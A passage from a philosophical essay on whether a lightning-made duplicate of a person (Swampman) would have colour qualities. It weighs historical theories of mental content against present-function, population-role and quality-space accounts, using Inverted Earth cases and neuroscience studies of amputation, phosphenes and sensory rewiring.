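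There may be real examples of such qualities. Some people have four types of colour receptor instead of the usual three, and a few of them can distinguish colours that look identical to other people. Porter (2020) argues that selection did not produce their additional colour states. Macpherson (2003), in *Novel Colours and the Content of Experience*, uses reports of novel colours, from experiments like the one in which viewers saw a reddish green, as a counterexample to theories that explain experience by what it represents. If our ancestors never came across anything reddish green, it is hard to see how selection could have favoured a state for indicating it. A historical theorist might treat the quality as a mixture of red and green, each with its own function, but Macpherson argues that explanations of this sort fail.

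The best answer to both examples may be the one Dretske could give for new smells, that a new state gets its function from the sense as a whole. That would allow these people to have colour qualities. But a function that belongs to the whole sense doesn't explain why one state is mental crimson and another mental scarlet, so the theorist would need to say more about the individual states.

### If the parent has no experience

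Peters also applies his example to theories on which having an experience is representing something in the right way. If the parent's state represents nothing, then the parent does not experience the snake, although its offspring do. Yet they all run away the same way. Peters concludes that on such a theory, experience makes no difference to what an animal does. That conflicts with the ordinary belief that pain makes a person pull their hand away from a hot plate. It is also unclear why experience evolved if it never helped an animal survive.

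Selection favoured hearts because they pumped blood, not because they had the function of pumping it. Similarly, selection could have favoured a state because it made animals run from snakes, and the state would have acquired its quality along with its function.

But if this answer is right, the quality did not help the animal to escape. On a historical theory, being mental crimson adds no more to a state's present effects than being caused by the sun adds to the pain of a burn. Bourget and Mendelovici raised this difficulty for Dretske.

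### Two laboratories

Richmond proposed in 2025 that philosophers should stop using Swampman as a counterexample and instead use him to illustrate a pattern of reasoning. To be a counterexample, Swampman must have representations, and Richmond agrees with Millikan's side that nobody has shown that he does. But we can still use him to find out whether scientific explanations depend on history.

Scientists often test whether something matters by removing it. Toads treat a piece of cardboard as prey if it has roughly a worm's shape and movement, so they cannot be relying on a worm's other features. Nobody objects that the cardboard isn't a real worm, because the experiment doesn't depend on its being one.

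Richmond also compares subjects who differ only in their history. Suppose Davidson goes to one laboratory and Swampman to another, and neither team knows which man it has. Both teams test his memory and perception, scan his brain and build models that use representations to explain what he can do. Richmond sees no reason why the models of Swampman would be less successful. If they are equally successful, explanations of this kind do not depend on a history of selection. And if a scientific concept should be defined by its role in explanations, representation should not be defined by selection.

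Experiments that remove something can mislead. A patient may manage without a brain area that used to do some work, because another area has taken over that work. Richmond therefore asks whether anything could be making up for Swampman's missing history. It is hard to think of a candidate, since the two teams use the same methods and do not know which man they have.

A history can help predict what a system will do even when the history is false. This matters for an example Papineau gave in 2001, which might seem to support the other side. Suppose someone uses an old bicycle as a spinning wheel. If you don't fully understand how it works, knowing that it began as a bicycle can explain why it spins so awkwardly. Similarly, knowing what a psychological state evolved to do can help a scientist predict its effects. But the team studying Swampman would get just as much help from wrongly assuming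 that he had evolved, because his brain has all the quirks of Davidson's.

Papineau could reply that the two teams are explaining the wrong thing, namely how one man perceives and remembers. He wants to know why so many species have systems with the same five features. He admits that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works now. He and Richmond therefore disagree mainly about which explanation should determine what representation is.

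Richmond's test applies directly to quality-space theory, which posits mental qualities to explain discrimination. Both teams could measure their man's just noticeable differences, work out the same quality space and use it to explain how he sorts cards. If qualities only have to explain discrimination, selection is not part of what they are. A follower of Dretske would answer that qualities also have to explain how experience can misrepresent things, and that this explanation requires functions.

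### From representation to qualities

An argument that Swampman represents nothing shows that he has no colour qualities only if we also accept that a state has its quality because of what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes representational theories of consciousness as attempts to take this step by extending an account of representation to experience. Dretske takes the step, so he could use Papineau's argument about kinds to support his own verdict on Swampman, though Papineau himself does not take it.

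Papineau (2023) holds in *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience* that conscious sensory experiences are intrinsic states of people. They represent things, but only in the way that a sentence does. The marks that make up "Elvis once visited Paris" could have meant something else, or nothing. Other philosophers have used "mental paint" for aspects of experience that do not consist in representing anything. Papineau thinks experience has only such aspects ("it's all paint").

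Papineau is a physicalist, and physical duplicates have the same intrinsic physical states. His view therefore implies that Swampman's conscious experience of the crimson card would be the same as Davidson's, even if it represented nothing. So Papineau defends a historical theory of representation but rejects a historical theory of conscious experience.

Papineau had already separated consciousness from beliefs and desires in 2001. A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to eat Swamppeople if they had no minds. Papineau first thought that they might be conscious even without beliefs and desires, which would be a reason not to kill them. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. Papineau eventually answered that we care about what states do, and that Swamppeople would have states that do what beliefs and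 desires do. But he did not withdraw the suggestion that they might be conscious, and he noted that he was setting aside theories that explain consciousness by representation.

One of Papineau's objections to such theories is that an experience is a concrete event with causes and effects, so it cannot consist in being accurate under certain conditions, which is an abstract relation to a way the world might be. This conclusion may not follow. Weighing two kilograms relates a bag to a number, but the bag's weight is still concrete and can break a shelf. A representationalist could say that accuracy conditions are likewise only a way of describing a concrete state.

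A historical theorist might instead apply the argument about kinds directly to colour qualities. Perhaps selection explains why animals that can tell colours apart can usually also remember them and recognise them in different light. That might show that a state needs a history of selection to have any colour quality, but it would not show what makes a state mental crimson, because the same general pressures favoured the ability to see both crimson and scarlet.

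The features of mental crimson could occur together in different people for at least two other reasons. People inherit similar visual systems from common ancestors, much as tigers inherit stripes. Or each person may have the same type of brain state, which produces all of these features, as the structure of H₂O produces the features of water. If mental crimson is that type of brain state, then Swampman has it.

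### Seeing crimson and thinking of Davidson's mother

Many people find it more obvious that Swampman sees colours than that he can think about particular people. Even some defenders of historical theories seem to share this intuition. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* says it is generally accepted that Swampman has no concept of Davidson's mother, whom he has never met. But in setting out the implications of teleosemantics, it allows that he might still have "phenomenal states" (states that feel a certain way). Papineau, too, finds it easier to doubt that Swampman can represent Nelson's Column than that he can represent the wetness of the water he is standing in.

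Millikan's discussion of reference suggests why. She argues that Swampman's disposition to recognise Davidson's wife is not enough to make his thoughts about her. He would not recognise her in a good enough disguise, and he might mistake her sister for her in the garden. On Millikan's view, only history, and not his present dispositions, can settle which of these reactions show whom he is thinking of and which are mistakes. Colour qualities seem to leave less to settle. Davidson can think of one of two women who look exactly alike and not the other, but if two cards look exactly alike, there does not seem to be a further question about which card's crimson he is seeing.

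Millikan also warns that some disputes about Swampman may be merely verbal. She recalls William James's story of a camping party that walked round a tree to get a better look at a squirrel, which kept to the far side of the trunk with its belly towards them. They argued about whether they had gone round the squirrel. They had been to its north, west, south and east, but never behind it, so the answer depended on what they meant by "going round".

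The question of whether Swampman "refers" to Davidson's wife could be only about words, since everyone agrees about what he does and where he came from. That is harder to believe about the question of whether he sees crimson. If his states have no colour quality, he seems to lack something Davidson had, whatever we call it.

The intuition about qualities is probably stronger than the one about reference, but that does not make it more reliable. When people ask themselves what Swampman sees, they may imagine a red card from his point of view. The card they imagine will seem red to them whether or not his visual state has a red quality.

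The intuition also seems to be mainly about consciousness, since people find it hard to believe that the card looks like nothing to Swampman. But on Rosenthal's theory, Swampman could have mental crimson without being conscious of it. Few people have a firm intuition about whether an unconscious state of Swampman's has that quality or merely functions like a state that has it. To show that it has the quality, the critic needs an argument about what qualities explain, such as one based on Richmond's two laboratories.

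## Present functions, typical roles and recent history

Dretske's theory explains how an experience can be wrong, but it implies that Swampman has no colour qualities. Several philosophers have tried to keep the explanation while avoiding this implication. Some define a state's function by what it contributes to an animal now. Others appeal to what would cause the state in optimal conditions, or to the role it typically plays in a population.

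### Functions without a past

On a historical theory, a stopped heart still has the function of pumping because pumping helped the animal's ancestors. Bence Nanay thinks it has that function because pumping would help this animal now. More exactly, he holds that a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the animal's inclusive fitness, roughly its success in passing on its genes directly or through relatives. Marshall Abrams had already argued in 2005 that a theory of content need not appeal to natural selection.

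*The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) reports that Nanay's main worry about historical theories is that they must specify which past hearts belong to the same type as a given present heart. Nanay doubts that they can do so without circularity.

Nanay applies the idea to states that guide action. To pick up a cup, a person has to represent its location, size and weight. A state of this kind represents a property if and only if carrying information about that property would contribute to the person's fitness. Swampman needs such information to pick up a cup as much as Davidson did, so he has such states as soon as he exists.

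This theory fits colour less well. Telling crimson from scarlet matters to Ana's customers, but it may make no difference to how many descendants she or her relatives have. If so, the theory doesn't give her two states different functions and can't explain why one is mental crimson and the other mental scarlet.

Timothy Schroeder bases functions on regulation instead. A regulating system detects any difference between its current state and its goal, and uses that feedback to reduce the difference, as the body does with its temperature. On this theory, a state represents prey if some system regulates it to correspond to the presence of prey. Swampman's brain regulates itself just as Davidson's did, so Swampman has representations too. Regulation could be as fine-grained as Ana's discrimination of reds, but colour vision may not contain the right feedback. When a red lamp makes a white card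 look red to Ana, perhaps nothing in her visual system detects the mistake until she takes the card to the window.

### Sugar cubes and blindfolds

Both theories depend on what a system would do, and therefore on its dispositions. Hundertmark points out that something can have a disposition without showing it. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because it would dissolve in standard conditions, which don't include cling film. Armour, by contrast, removes a knight's vulnerability, so we have to take the armour into account when we ask what would happen in an attack.

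Suppose Ana puts on a blindfold. If the blindfold is like armour, her visual system is no longer disposed to match its states to the cards, so on Schroeder's theory those states represent nothing. Darkness or severed optic nerves would have the same effect. Yet people can hallucinate or picture things in the dark, and Hundertmark cites a 1995 study of patients who had visual imagery despite damage to the visual cortex. Nanay's theory faces a similar problem with animals in captive breeding programmes. If keepers decide which animals breed, an animal's actions may have no effect on its fitness. But the animal still acts, and on Nanay's view acting requires representations.

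If the blindfold is like cling film, the theorist has to specify the standard conditions. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible answer is a healthy body in suitable surroundings, with everything working as designed. But in living things, "design" refers to past selection. A theory that relies on design therefore depends on history again, and implies that Swampman has no representations.

The last step is more convincing for missing eyes than for blindfolds. We can leave cling film out of the standard conditions for a sugar cube without knowing where the cube came from. Similarly, we can say that Ana's states would match the cards if she took the blindfold off, and that Swampman's would too. Missing eyes are harder because, as the adapter objection showed, many devices would enable her cortex to respond to something, and past selection is an obvious way to choose among them. A theorist who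 won't appeal to past selection can accept that Ana's states lost their content when she lost her eyes, but then has trouble explaining her dream of a crimson curtain.

Hundertmark applies the dilemma to any theory of content that requires dispositions whose exercise depends on the wider body or surroundings. Quality-space theory seems to be one, since Ana's ability to sort cards depends on her eyes and the light. If so, the dilemma is no reason to prefer quality-space theory to a theory of present functions.

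### Tye's optimal conditions

Tye writes the standard conditions into the definition of representation. His formula from 2000, which Bourget and Mendelovici quote, comes to this:

> A state S of a creature represents P if and only if, in optimal conditions, S would occur in the creature when and only when P was the case, and because P was the case.

A white card under a red lamp can cause the state that represents red. The definition can count this as an error without reference to selection, because red lamps are not optimal conditions, though this depends on what "optimal" means.

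Macpherson (2000), in *Representational Theories of Phenomenal Character*, discusses Tye's attempts to explain how Swampman's states could represent colours. On Tye's account, conditions are optimal for evolved creatures when their senses work as they were designed to. Swampman's senses have no design, so for him optimal conditions are those in which he flourishes. He flourishes on Earth as well as Davidson did, so his states represent the same colours as Davidson's, and he has mental crimson from the start.

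But Swampman could flourish in more than one set of conditions. On Block's Inverted Earth, everything has the complementary colour of its counterpart on Earth, so the sky is yellow. If Swampman lived there with lenses that swapped the colours back, he would flourish just as well, but yellow things would cause in him the state that blue things cause on Earth. Tye therefore gives priority to the conditions in which Swampman starts out. If someone later fits him with the lenses and takes him to Inverted Earth, Tye counts the lenses as interfering with Swampman's eyes, as they would with anyone's.

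Speaks (2009), in *Inverted earth*, asks whether this account can cover a duplicate who forms on Inverted Earth with the lenses already in place. The lenses are as much a part of his original body as his corneas, nobody has interfered with him, and he flourishes. By Tye's standard, his state seems to represent yellow when he looks at the sky. A Swampman who formed on Earth and received his lenses on the journey could be physically identical to him and live on the same planet, yet would see the sky as blue. Only their pasts differ, so on this reading Tye holds a historical view, even though the only history Swampman needs is his first moment.

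Tye could say that the lenses distort both men's vision, but whether a lens interferes with an eye seems to depend on how it got there. Bain (2007), in *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*, imagines a species just like us except for an extra layer on the cornea, a millimetre thick and identical atom for atom to an inverting lens. It is hard to see this layer as interference, because it evolved with the rest of the eye.

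Bourget and Mendelovici call Tye's solution "implausibly ad hoc". The two readings of "optimal" do share an idea, that a sense represents what it would respond to if nothing had interfered with it. Selection gives us some reason to treat an eye's evolved condition as the standard. It is less clear why the condition produced by a lightning strike should be a standard too. If a second bolt fused lenses to Swampman's eyes, Tye would presumably call that interference, even though lightning also made the eyes.

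### Lewis's madman

Hundertmark thinks the most promising escape from the dilemma is to consider what a type of state does in general, rather than what it does in one creature. David Lewis proposed something similar for pain in his 1980 paper "Mad Pain and Martian Pain". Lewis imagines a madman whose pain has unusual causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it, and it makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers. He also imagines a Martian who winces and groans as we do, but whose pain consists in the inflation of small cavities in his feet. Lewis wanted a theory on which both are in pain.

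Lewis proposes that someone is in pain if they are in the state that plays the role of pain in the appropriate population. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that injuries cause in most human beings, even though it plays a different role in him. The Martian is in pain because his state plays the role of pain among Martians.

Lewis gives four considerations for choosing the population. It should preferably be us, since the concept of pain is ours. It should include the individual in question, who should not be exceptional in it, and it should be a natural kind such as a species. For an ordinary person, the human population meets all four. The madman is exceptional in that population and the Martian doesn't belong to it, but in each case the other considerations are enough to determine which population to use.

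Swampman may not be human if being human requires human ancestors, but for most purposes this doesn't matter. He has the same types of brain state as we do, and they play the usual roles in him. He is therefore in pain when he stubs his toe, whether we compare him with human beings, with things built like human beings or only with Davidson.

The choice of population matters more for a lightning-made duplicate of the madman. On Lewis's theory, the madman is in pain because he is one of us. If his duplicate isn't one of us, the duplicate's state may play the role of pain only in populations that he doesn't belong to or that aren't natural kinds. The theory could then imply that two physical duplicates differ in whether they are in pain because only one has human ancestors. A theorist can avoid this by defining the population by physical makeup rather than by descent.

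We could extend the idea to colour by saying that mental crimson is the state that typically plays the crimson role in the appropriate population. A state plays this role if crimson things cause it and it enables people to tell crimson from other reds. In Lewis (1983), *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, part of pain's role is to enable people to recognise it when it comes again, and mental crimson could have a similar role. Lewis held that being pain and feeling painful are the same thing, so his theory would explain the quality and its feel together. Someone who separates quality from consciousness could use the theory to explain only the quality.

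This extension can handle cases of missing eyes. Ana's state is still mental crimson after she loses her eyes, because crimson things cause that type of state in most people. Swamp-Ana has never had eyes, but her state is also mental crimson if we compare her with people. We can also choose an adapter for her by copying the usual connection in other people, so she doesn't need to have had one herself.

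A drawback is that Ana's qualities now depend on other people. Lewis considers a small group in whom the states that are pain and thirst for most of us have swapped roles. He accepts that there may be no way to settle whether such a person is in pain or thirsty. Suppose similarly that in one person in twenty, green things cause the state that red things cause in the rest of us. When these people look at grass, they have mental red if we go by the state's typical role in the whole population, but mental green if we go by its typical role in their own group. If they had more children than the rest of us and became the majority, our own qualities could change without any change in our brains or surroundings. Counting past generations in the population would delay the change, but only by making qualities depend on history.

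Elliott, in *Of mice and madmen*, argues that the theory's problem is worse than this. One unusual person hardly affects what is typical in a population of millions, so we can interpret Ana as having blue experiences when she looks at tomatoes and count her as an exception. The same goes for anyone else, so Elliott concludes that on Lewis's method we can interpret any individual as experiencing blue, red or green. One might try to rule this out by requiring Ana's state to be of the same physical type as other people's mental blue. But no two brains are exactly alike, so the theorist then needs a principled way to match Ana's brain states with theirs.

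### A trip to Inverted Earth

Gilbert Harman invented the Inverted Earth thought experiment in 1982 to illustrate the view that the colours we experience depend partly on our normal surroundings. Block (1990), in *Inverted Earth*, used it to argue against that view. In Block's version, scientists fit a sleeping traveller with inverting lenses, change her skin pigments so that she won't notice a difference in the colour of her body, and put her in the place of a counterpart on Inverted Earth. She notices no change when she wakes up. The yellow sky affects her as a blue sky did at home, and the inhabitants call it "blue", which is their word for yellow.

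Block thinks that the traveller's experience of the sky represents blue at first. Someone who moved to Putnam's Twin Earth would eventually mean the local liquid by "water", and Block argues that after enough time the traveller's words, thoughts and experiences will likewise represent the colours around her, so her experience of the sky will represent yellow. But it will still be like her experiences of blue things on Earth, since she has noticed no change. Block concludes that what an experience is like cannot be the same as what it represents.

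Block later suggested that the experiment could use two large isolated buildings instead of planets, and virtual-reality goggles instead of lenses. No one has run this experiment, which would keep a person in such a building for forty years, so the table below gives the quality that theories assign to the traveller's state when she looks at the yellow sky.

| View | First morning | After forty years |
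|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Mental blue | Mental blue |
| Tye in 2000 | Mental blue | Mental blue |
| Block | Mental blue | Mental blue, now representing yellow |
| Harman's view | Mental blue | Mental yellow |
| Quality-space theory, if the lenses are part of her eyes (inferred) | Mental yellow | Mental yellow |
| Quality-space theory, if the lenses are part of her surroundings (inferred) | Mental blue | Mental blue |
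| Clark (inferred) | Mental blue | Mental blue |
| Lewis, compared with people on Earth (inferred) | Mental blue | Mental blue |

Dretske and Tye agree for different reasons, Dretske because of the state's evolved function and Tye because of the lenses.

Quality-space theory has two rows because Rosenthal identifies a quality by what it enables the perceiver to pick out. With the lenses in, her state enables her to pick out yellow things. If the lenses are now part of her visual system, the state became mental yellow during the operation. If they are more like tinted spectacles, we can test her without them, and the state still enables her to pick out blue things, so it is still mental blue. How long she has worn the lenses doesn't matter in either case. Theories of present functions seem to give the same two answers.

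It may seem absurd that all the traveller's colour qualities could change overnight without her noticing. Unlike Dretske and Tye, Rosenthal separates a quality from a person's awareness of it, so he can reply that her thoughts could still classify a visual state as blue after its quality had changed. Some viewers in Grimes's experiment similarly failed to notice that something green had turned red. But they missed a change in one object during an eye movement, whereas the traveller would be wrong about every colour she sees for the rest of her life.

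### How long is long enough?

Only Harman's view requires the quality to change after some time, and it is hard to say how the change could happen. Suppose it takes ten years. After five, the traveller's state might represent blue and yellow equally, but no quality seems to correspond to that. The quality couldn't pass through green, because the sky was blue on Earth and is yellow here, so nothing in either place would make the state represent green. And if the quality switched from blue to yellow instantly, she ought to notice. Bartlett reports in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth* that this problem led Tye to abandon the view.

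Tye had earlier suggested that the traveller to Inverted Earth fails to notice a change in her experience because her memories change too. She would remember the skies of Earth as yellow, and so find nothing different. Macpherson tests this suggestion with Morag, a holiday courier who travels back and forth between Earth and Inverted Earth. Morag wears inverting lenses only on Inverted Earth, and puts them in or takes them out on a grey spaceship. If each planet determines what her experiences represent while she is on it, her memories must change during the flight. But she could picture the skies of Earth all the way and notice no change. One could reply that Morag's surroundings include both planets. Her state would then track neither blue nor yellow, so on the theory it would represent no colour.

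Lycan suggests that the change might be too gradual to notice. Bartlett answers by imagining a traveller, Kay, who has had surgery on her visual system so that she can detect very slow changes. If Kay says that tomatoes look different, something in her body must have made her say so. The change in her experience could then be due to a change in her body rather than to her new surroundings. Bartlett adds that Harman's side has to give a positive reason to think that the quality changes, not just explain why nobody would notice.

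*On the Asymmetry between Twin Earth and Inverted Earth* rejects the idea that the length of a traveller's stay matters. A newcomer to Twin Earth can already see the liquid there, and needs time only for her words to come to refer to it. The traveller to Inverted Earth wears lenses that prevent her from seeing the colours of things, and it is implausible that she would come to see them just by staying longer.

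Theories on which the quality never changes have their own difficulty. Dretske and Tye both accept that the traveller's beliefs adapt, so that after forty years, when she says the sky looks "blue", she means that it looks yellow. But on their theories her experience still has a blue quality. Macpherson (2005) concludes in *Colour Inversion Problems for Representationalism* that, on these theories, she is badly wrong about her own experience while she is having it.

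The traveller might mean only that the sky looks the way things of that colour usually look to her, which would be true. Macpherson replies by imagining a room in which every object keeps changing colour while a series of lenses compensates, so that a tomato always looks red. Someone in the room can still truly say that the tomato looks red, although no single colour usually causes that experience any more. Dretske and Tye could instead deny that the traveller's colour words and beliefs change so completely. Macpherson thinks they would then have to give up part of the standard view of meaning that they share with Putnam, but it may be acceptable to give it up for colour words.

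Duration also matters for Dretske's theory beyond a single lifetime. Suppose settlers on Inverted Earth fit every newborn child with lenses. Over many generations, selection might favour their visual states for indicating the colours around them. Dretske's theory then seems to imply that their descendants have mental yellow when they look at the sky. No one would live through the whole change, so no one would have to fail to notice it. But some generation in the middle would have states with two histories of selection, one for indicating blue and the other for indicating yellow, and the theory does not determine which would prevail.

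A theory that counts recent history could let Swampman acquire qualities sooner than the traveller changes hers, because he has no earlier role to replace. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* argues that he has states with content, or will very soon, depending on how well his skills suit his surroundings. Suppose that one day of sorting cards on Earth gives one of his states the quality of mental blue, and that he then spends fifty years on Inverted Earth with lenses in his eyes. If the first role always has priority, the state keeps that quality despite the fifty years. If the longer role has priority, the quality has to change at some point, and the theorist has to explain what he sees while it changes.

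## Evidence from lost, rerouted and newly gained senses

*Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* (Hurley and Noë, 2003) discusses a man, described by James Taylor in 1962, who wore goggles that swapped left and right. At first his right hand looked as if it were on his left, and the whole scene seemed to move around him when he turned his head. Later he began to see a ghostly copy of an object in its true position. After a lot of cycling, buildings on his left looked as if they were on the left again, but the writing on their signs still looked back to front until he practised reading.

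Charles Harris thought that people who wear such goggles adapt through a change in their sense of where their limbs are, not in their vision. On his account, a wearer's right hand comes to feel as if it is on the left, where the wearer sees it. The reversed scene then becomes familiar, as mirror writing does with practice, and the wearer mistakes it for a normal one. Hurley and Noë doubt that Harris's account describes a different experience from Taylor's, since a fully adapted wearer could do the same things on either account.

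The practice gave the wearer a new history, but it presumably changed his brain too. If the quality of his visual states did change, a historical theorist can attribute that to the new history, and a present-capacity theorist to the changed brain.

### A missing hand

Amputation might separate past from present more cleanly, because it suddenly ends what a sense can do and leaves its past as it was.

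The primary somatosensory cortex is a strip of brain containing a map of the body, with the face next to the hand. Older experiments suggested that the face takes over the hand's part of the map after an amputation. But the human studies compared amputees with other people, so they could not show how an amputee's own map had changed. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) instead followed three adults through an arm amputation. They scanned each person's brain twice before the operation and repeatedly afterwards, for six months in one case, eighteen months in another and five years in the third. They also scanned 16 people who had both arms.

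In the scanner, the participants tapped one finger at a time, pursed their lips or flexed their toes. After the operation, all three still felt the missing hand vividly and could move its fingers at will, so they tapped those fingers. The muscles left in the arm contracted, and imagining the movement did not activate the cortex in the way that attempting it did, so the participants were doing more than imagining it.

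The map hardly changed. Schone and colleagues trained a computer program on scans from before the operation to recognise which finger a person was moving, then tested it on later scans. It was right about 90 per cent of the time for the two participants they followed for six and eighteen months. It was right 67 per cent of the time, still better than chance, for the participant they followed for five years, who had moved the hand poorly even before losing it. Lip activity did not spread into the hand's area. Some comparisons suggested that the fingers had become slightly less distinct, and three people are a small sample, but their maps resembled those of 26 people who had lost an arm 23.5 years earlier on average. Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues (2016), in *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand*, also found separate areas for the missing fingers decades after amputation.

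A touch on the thumb feels different from a touch on the little finger, and we can count that as a difference in mental quality. The existing-organs reading of "can discriminate" implies that people who lose a hand also lose these qualities, because nothing can touch its fingers any more. That is hard to reconcile with experiments, cited by Schone and colleagues, in which electrical stimulation of the cortex, or of nerves in the arm, made amputees feel sensations in the missing hand. A defender of this reading could say that amputees still discriminate between attempts to move different fingers, but telling one's own actions apart seems an odd basis for the quality of a touch.

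The results do not favour the historical view over the internal-order reading, since the map kept its order as well as its history. Someone whose map had broken down would be a better test case. If that person's phantom fingers all felt the same, the internal-order reading would explain why. A historical theorist could still reply that the states with the old functions no longer occurred.

### Colours after blindness

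The closest evidence on colour comes from people who see spots of light, called phosphenes, when an experimenter stimulates their visual cortex. *A framework for the first-person internal sensation of visual perception in mammals* describes blind patients who saw a spot like a distant star when stimulated through an implanted electrode. According to the paper, only blind people who once had some sight see phosphenes.

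According to the review *Playing the electric light orchestra*, volunteers in some studies saw colourless phosphenes, while others saw vivid reds, blues or greens, or "unreal" colours that seemed to come from another world. The review suggests that brain changes after loss of sight might explain some of this variation, but so might electrode position and the pattern of stimulation. A blind person's colourless phosphene is therefore weak evidence that they have lost their mental colours.

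Suppose a surgeon stimulates eyeless Ana's visual cortex and she sees a red spot. This spot poses the same problem for the existing-organs reading as her dream of a crimson curtain. If she learned to tell which electrode was on by the colour of the spot, her state would let her detect an electrode and not a red thing. It would be strange to conclude that the state's quality was no longer mental red. Dretske's theory avoids this conclusion because the state still has the function of indicating red. A present-capacity theorist can also avoid it by adopting the restored-organ or internal-order reading.

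The finding that phosphenes require earlier sight may not support the historical view. Seeing leaves lasting connections in the brain, so people who once saw differ physically from people who never did. Earlier sight may therefore be a cause of the capacity for visual qualities without being part of what those qualities are.

### Old quality or new input?

Hurley and Noë ask whether an area of cortex keeps its old quality when it starts to receive signals from a new source, or takes on the quality of the new input. Suppose a person loses an arm, and signals from the face begin to reach the area that touches to the arm used to activate. If activity there still feels like a touch to the arm, Hurley and Noë call this cortical dominance. If it comes to feel like a touch to the face, they call it cortical deference.

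Some amputees who are stroked on the face also feel a stroke on the missing arm. Hurley and Noë give this as an example of dominance, and their explanation relies on the older view that signals from the face take over the arm's area of the brain. The scans by Schone and colleagues cast doubt on that explanation, though not on the amputees' reports. If signals from the face never take over the area, the sensations need another explanation and are no longer clear evidence of dominance.

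Their other example is synaesthesia, in which some people see colours when they hear words or read numerals. Spoken words activate a colour area of their visual cortex. For example, "Wednesday" might look yellow because it activates the cells that yellow things normally activate. It is unclear whether synaesthetes have unusual connections in the brain. In one test, people looked at a page of 2s on which mirror-image 5s formed a pattern. Most could not see the pattern, but it was obvious to synaesthetes because they saw the two numerals in different colours.

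This test raises a problem for Rosenthal, because a colour quality enables synaesthetes to tell numerals apart. He can reply that the same quality also enables them to pick out yellow things, and that this role makes it mental yellow, but he then needs a reason to give that role priority over its role in telling numerals apart. A historical theorist has a reason, because colour vision evolved to detect colours, not numerals. Rosenthal might answer that the numeral simply looks yellow to the synaesthete, who is therefore still using the quality to respond to an apparent colour.

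### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

Some evidence for deference comes from surgery on newborn ferrets. Experimenters redirected nerves from the retina to the part of the thalamus that normally relays signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex developed a map of the retina, and some of its cells came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do.

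Hurley and Noë describe an experiment, published in 2000, on ferrets with this rewiring on only one side of the brain. The ferrets first learned, using the normal side, to respond one way to lights and another way to sounds. The experimenters then showed them lights in a part of the visual field that only the rewired side could register, and the ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights. They could also tell coarser stripes from finer ones through the rewired pathway, though with lower acuity than normal vision.

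*The nature of consciousness in the visually deprived brain* (Kupers, Pietrini and colleagues, 2011) reviews similar work on hamsters. Rewired hamsters learned visual tasks as well as normal hamsters did, but lost the ability when experimenters damaged their auditory cortex, so they had been using that cortex for the visual tasks. Some of its cells responded equally well to lights and sounds.

According to quality-space theory, the ferrets' states have visual qualities because those states enable the animals to discriminate visible things. Ned Block has questioned whether the experiment shows this, since a brain area's role could change while the quality of its activity stayed the same. Block assumes here that quality is more than perceptual role, which Rosenthal denies.

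The historical view's prediction here depends on what gives a state its function. If it is the area of cortex where the state occurs, a flash should put the ferrets into a state with the function of indicating a sound, and they should give the response for sounds. They don't. If it is the sense organ, the retina's signals can keep the function of indicating light wherever they go, because the retina evolved to respond to light. The ferrets' responses therefore give historical theorists a reason to attribute function to the sense organ rather than the area of cortex, but no reason to abandon the historical view.

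### Tingling on the tongue

People can describe what they feel when an experimenter stimulates rerouted cortex. Kupers and colleagues studied people blind from birth and blindfolded sighted people, all of whom trained for a week with a tongue display. This device turns a camera's image into weak electrical pulses on the tongue, and users learn to detect shapes and movement with it.

Before and after the training, the experimenters applied transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a magnetic pulse through the skull, to the visual cortex. Before training, TMS produced phosphenes in the sighted people but not in the blind people. After training, it made the blind people feel a brief tingling on the tongue. Its strength and position depended on which part of the visual cortex the pulse reached.

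Maurice Ptito and colleagues obtained a similar result with Braille readers in *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers* (2007). When they stimulated the visual cortex of people who had become blind early in life, some felt touches on their fingers. People who read more Braille, and read it faster, seemed to have more sites in the visual cortex where stimulation had this effect. Ptito and colleagues took this as evidence for deference.

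The sensation might instead arise in the areas for touch. Ptito and colleagues think that a chain of connections links the visual cortex to these areas, so a pulse to the visual cortex might send a signal along this chain. The visual cortex would then be a new place from which to trigger an existing tactile quality, without having acquired one of its own.

Other evidence suggests that visual cortex does contribute to touch in blind people. Hurley and Noë describe experiments in which TMS to the visual cortex made early-blind people misread Braille and feel missing or extra dots. Sighted people made no such errors. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* describes a blind woman, an expert Braille reader, who could no longer read Braille after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides. But activity in a brain area does not always mean that the area contributes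 to the task. Silson, Gouws and colleagues, in *Abstracts of Scottish Vision Group 2022 Meeting*, studied a person with poor vision who reads both enlarged print and Braille. Parts of this person's visual cortex responded to Braille characters under the finger but played no causal role in telling them apart.

One study points towards dominance. In *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience*, 18 blind people and 10 blindfolded sighted people spent three months learning to recognise shapes by touch. Seven of the blind people said they saw flashes of light that matched the touches. Touch activated the visual cortex in those seven and in none of the other eleven blind people. The people who felt tingling in the tongue study had been blind from birth, so the difference between the studies might depend on whether a person could once see.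 If so, activity in the visual cortex may keep its visual quality in people who once saw, and take on the quality of touch in people who never did.

That would look like an effect of history, but earlier vision could make the difference by leaving physical traces. The tongue study has the same limitation, because a week of training gave the participants both a new history of learning and new or stronger connections, and either could explain their tingling. The results are clearer evidence against the theory that a brain area's evolved function fixes the quality of whatever happens there.

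Hurley and Noë think the quality of an experience depends on the perceiver's practical knowledge of how sensory signals change with movement, rather than on the cortical area or the sense organ. For example, as a person walks, things ahead look larger and others disappear behind nearer things. People who used an early device that turned a camera's image into vibrations on the back came to perceive objects at a distance, sometimes within minutes, but only if they controlled the camera. On this theory, cortex defers when a person's actions connect the new input with the rest of perception. It dominates when the input lacks this connection and is left "dangling", as when an experimenter strokes an amputee's face.

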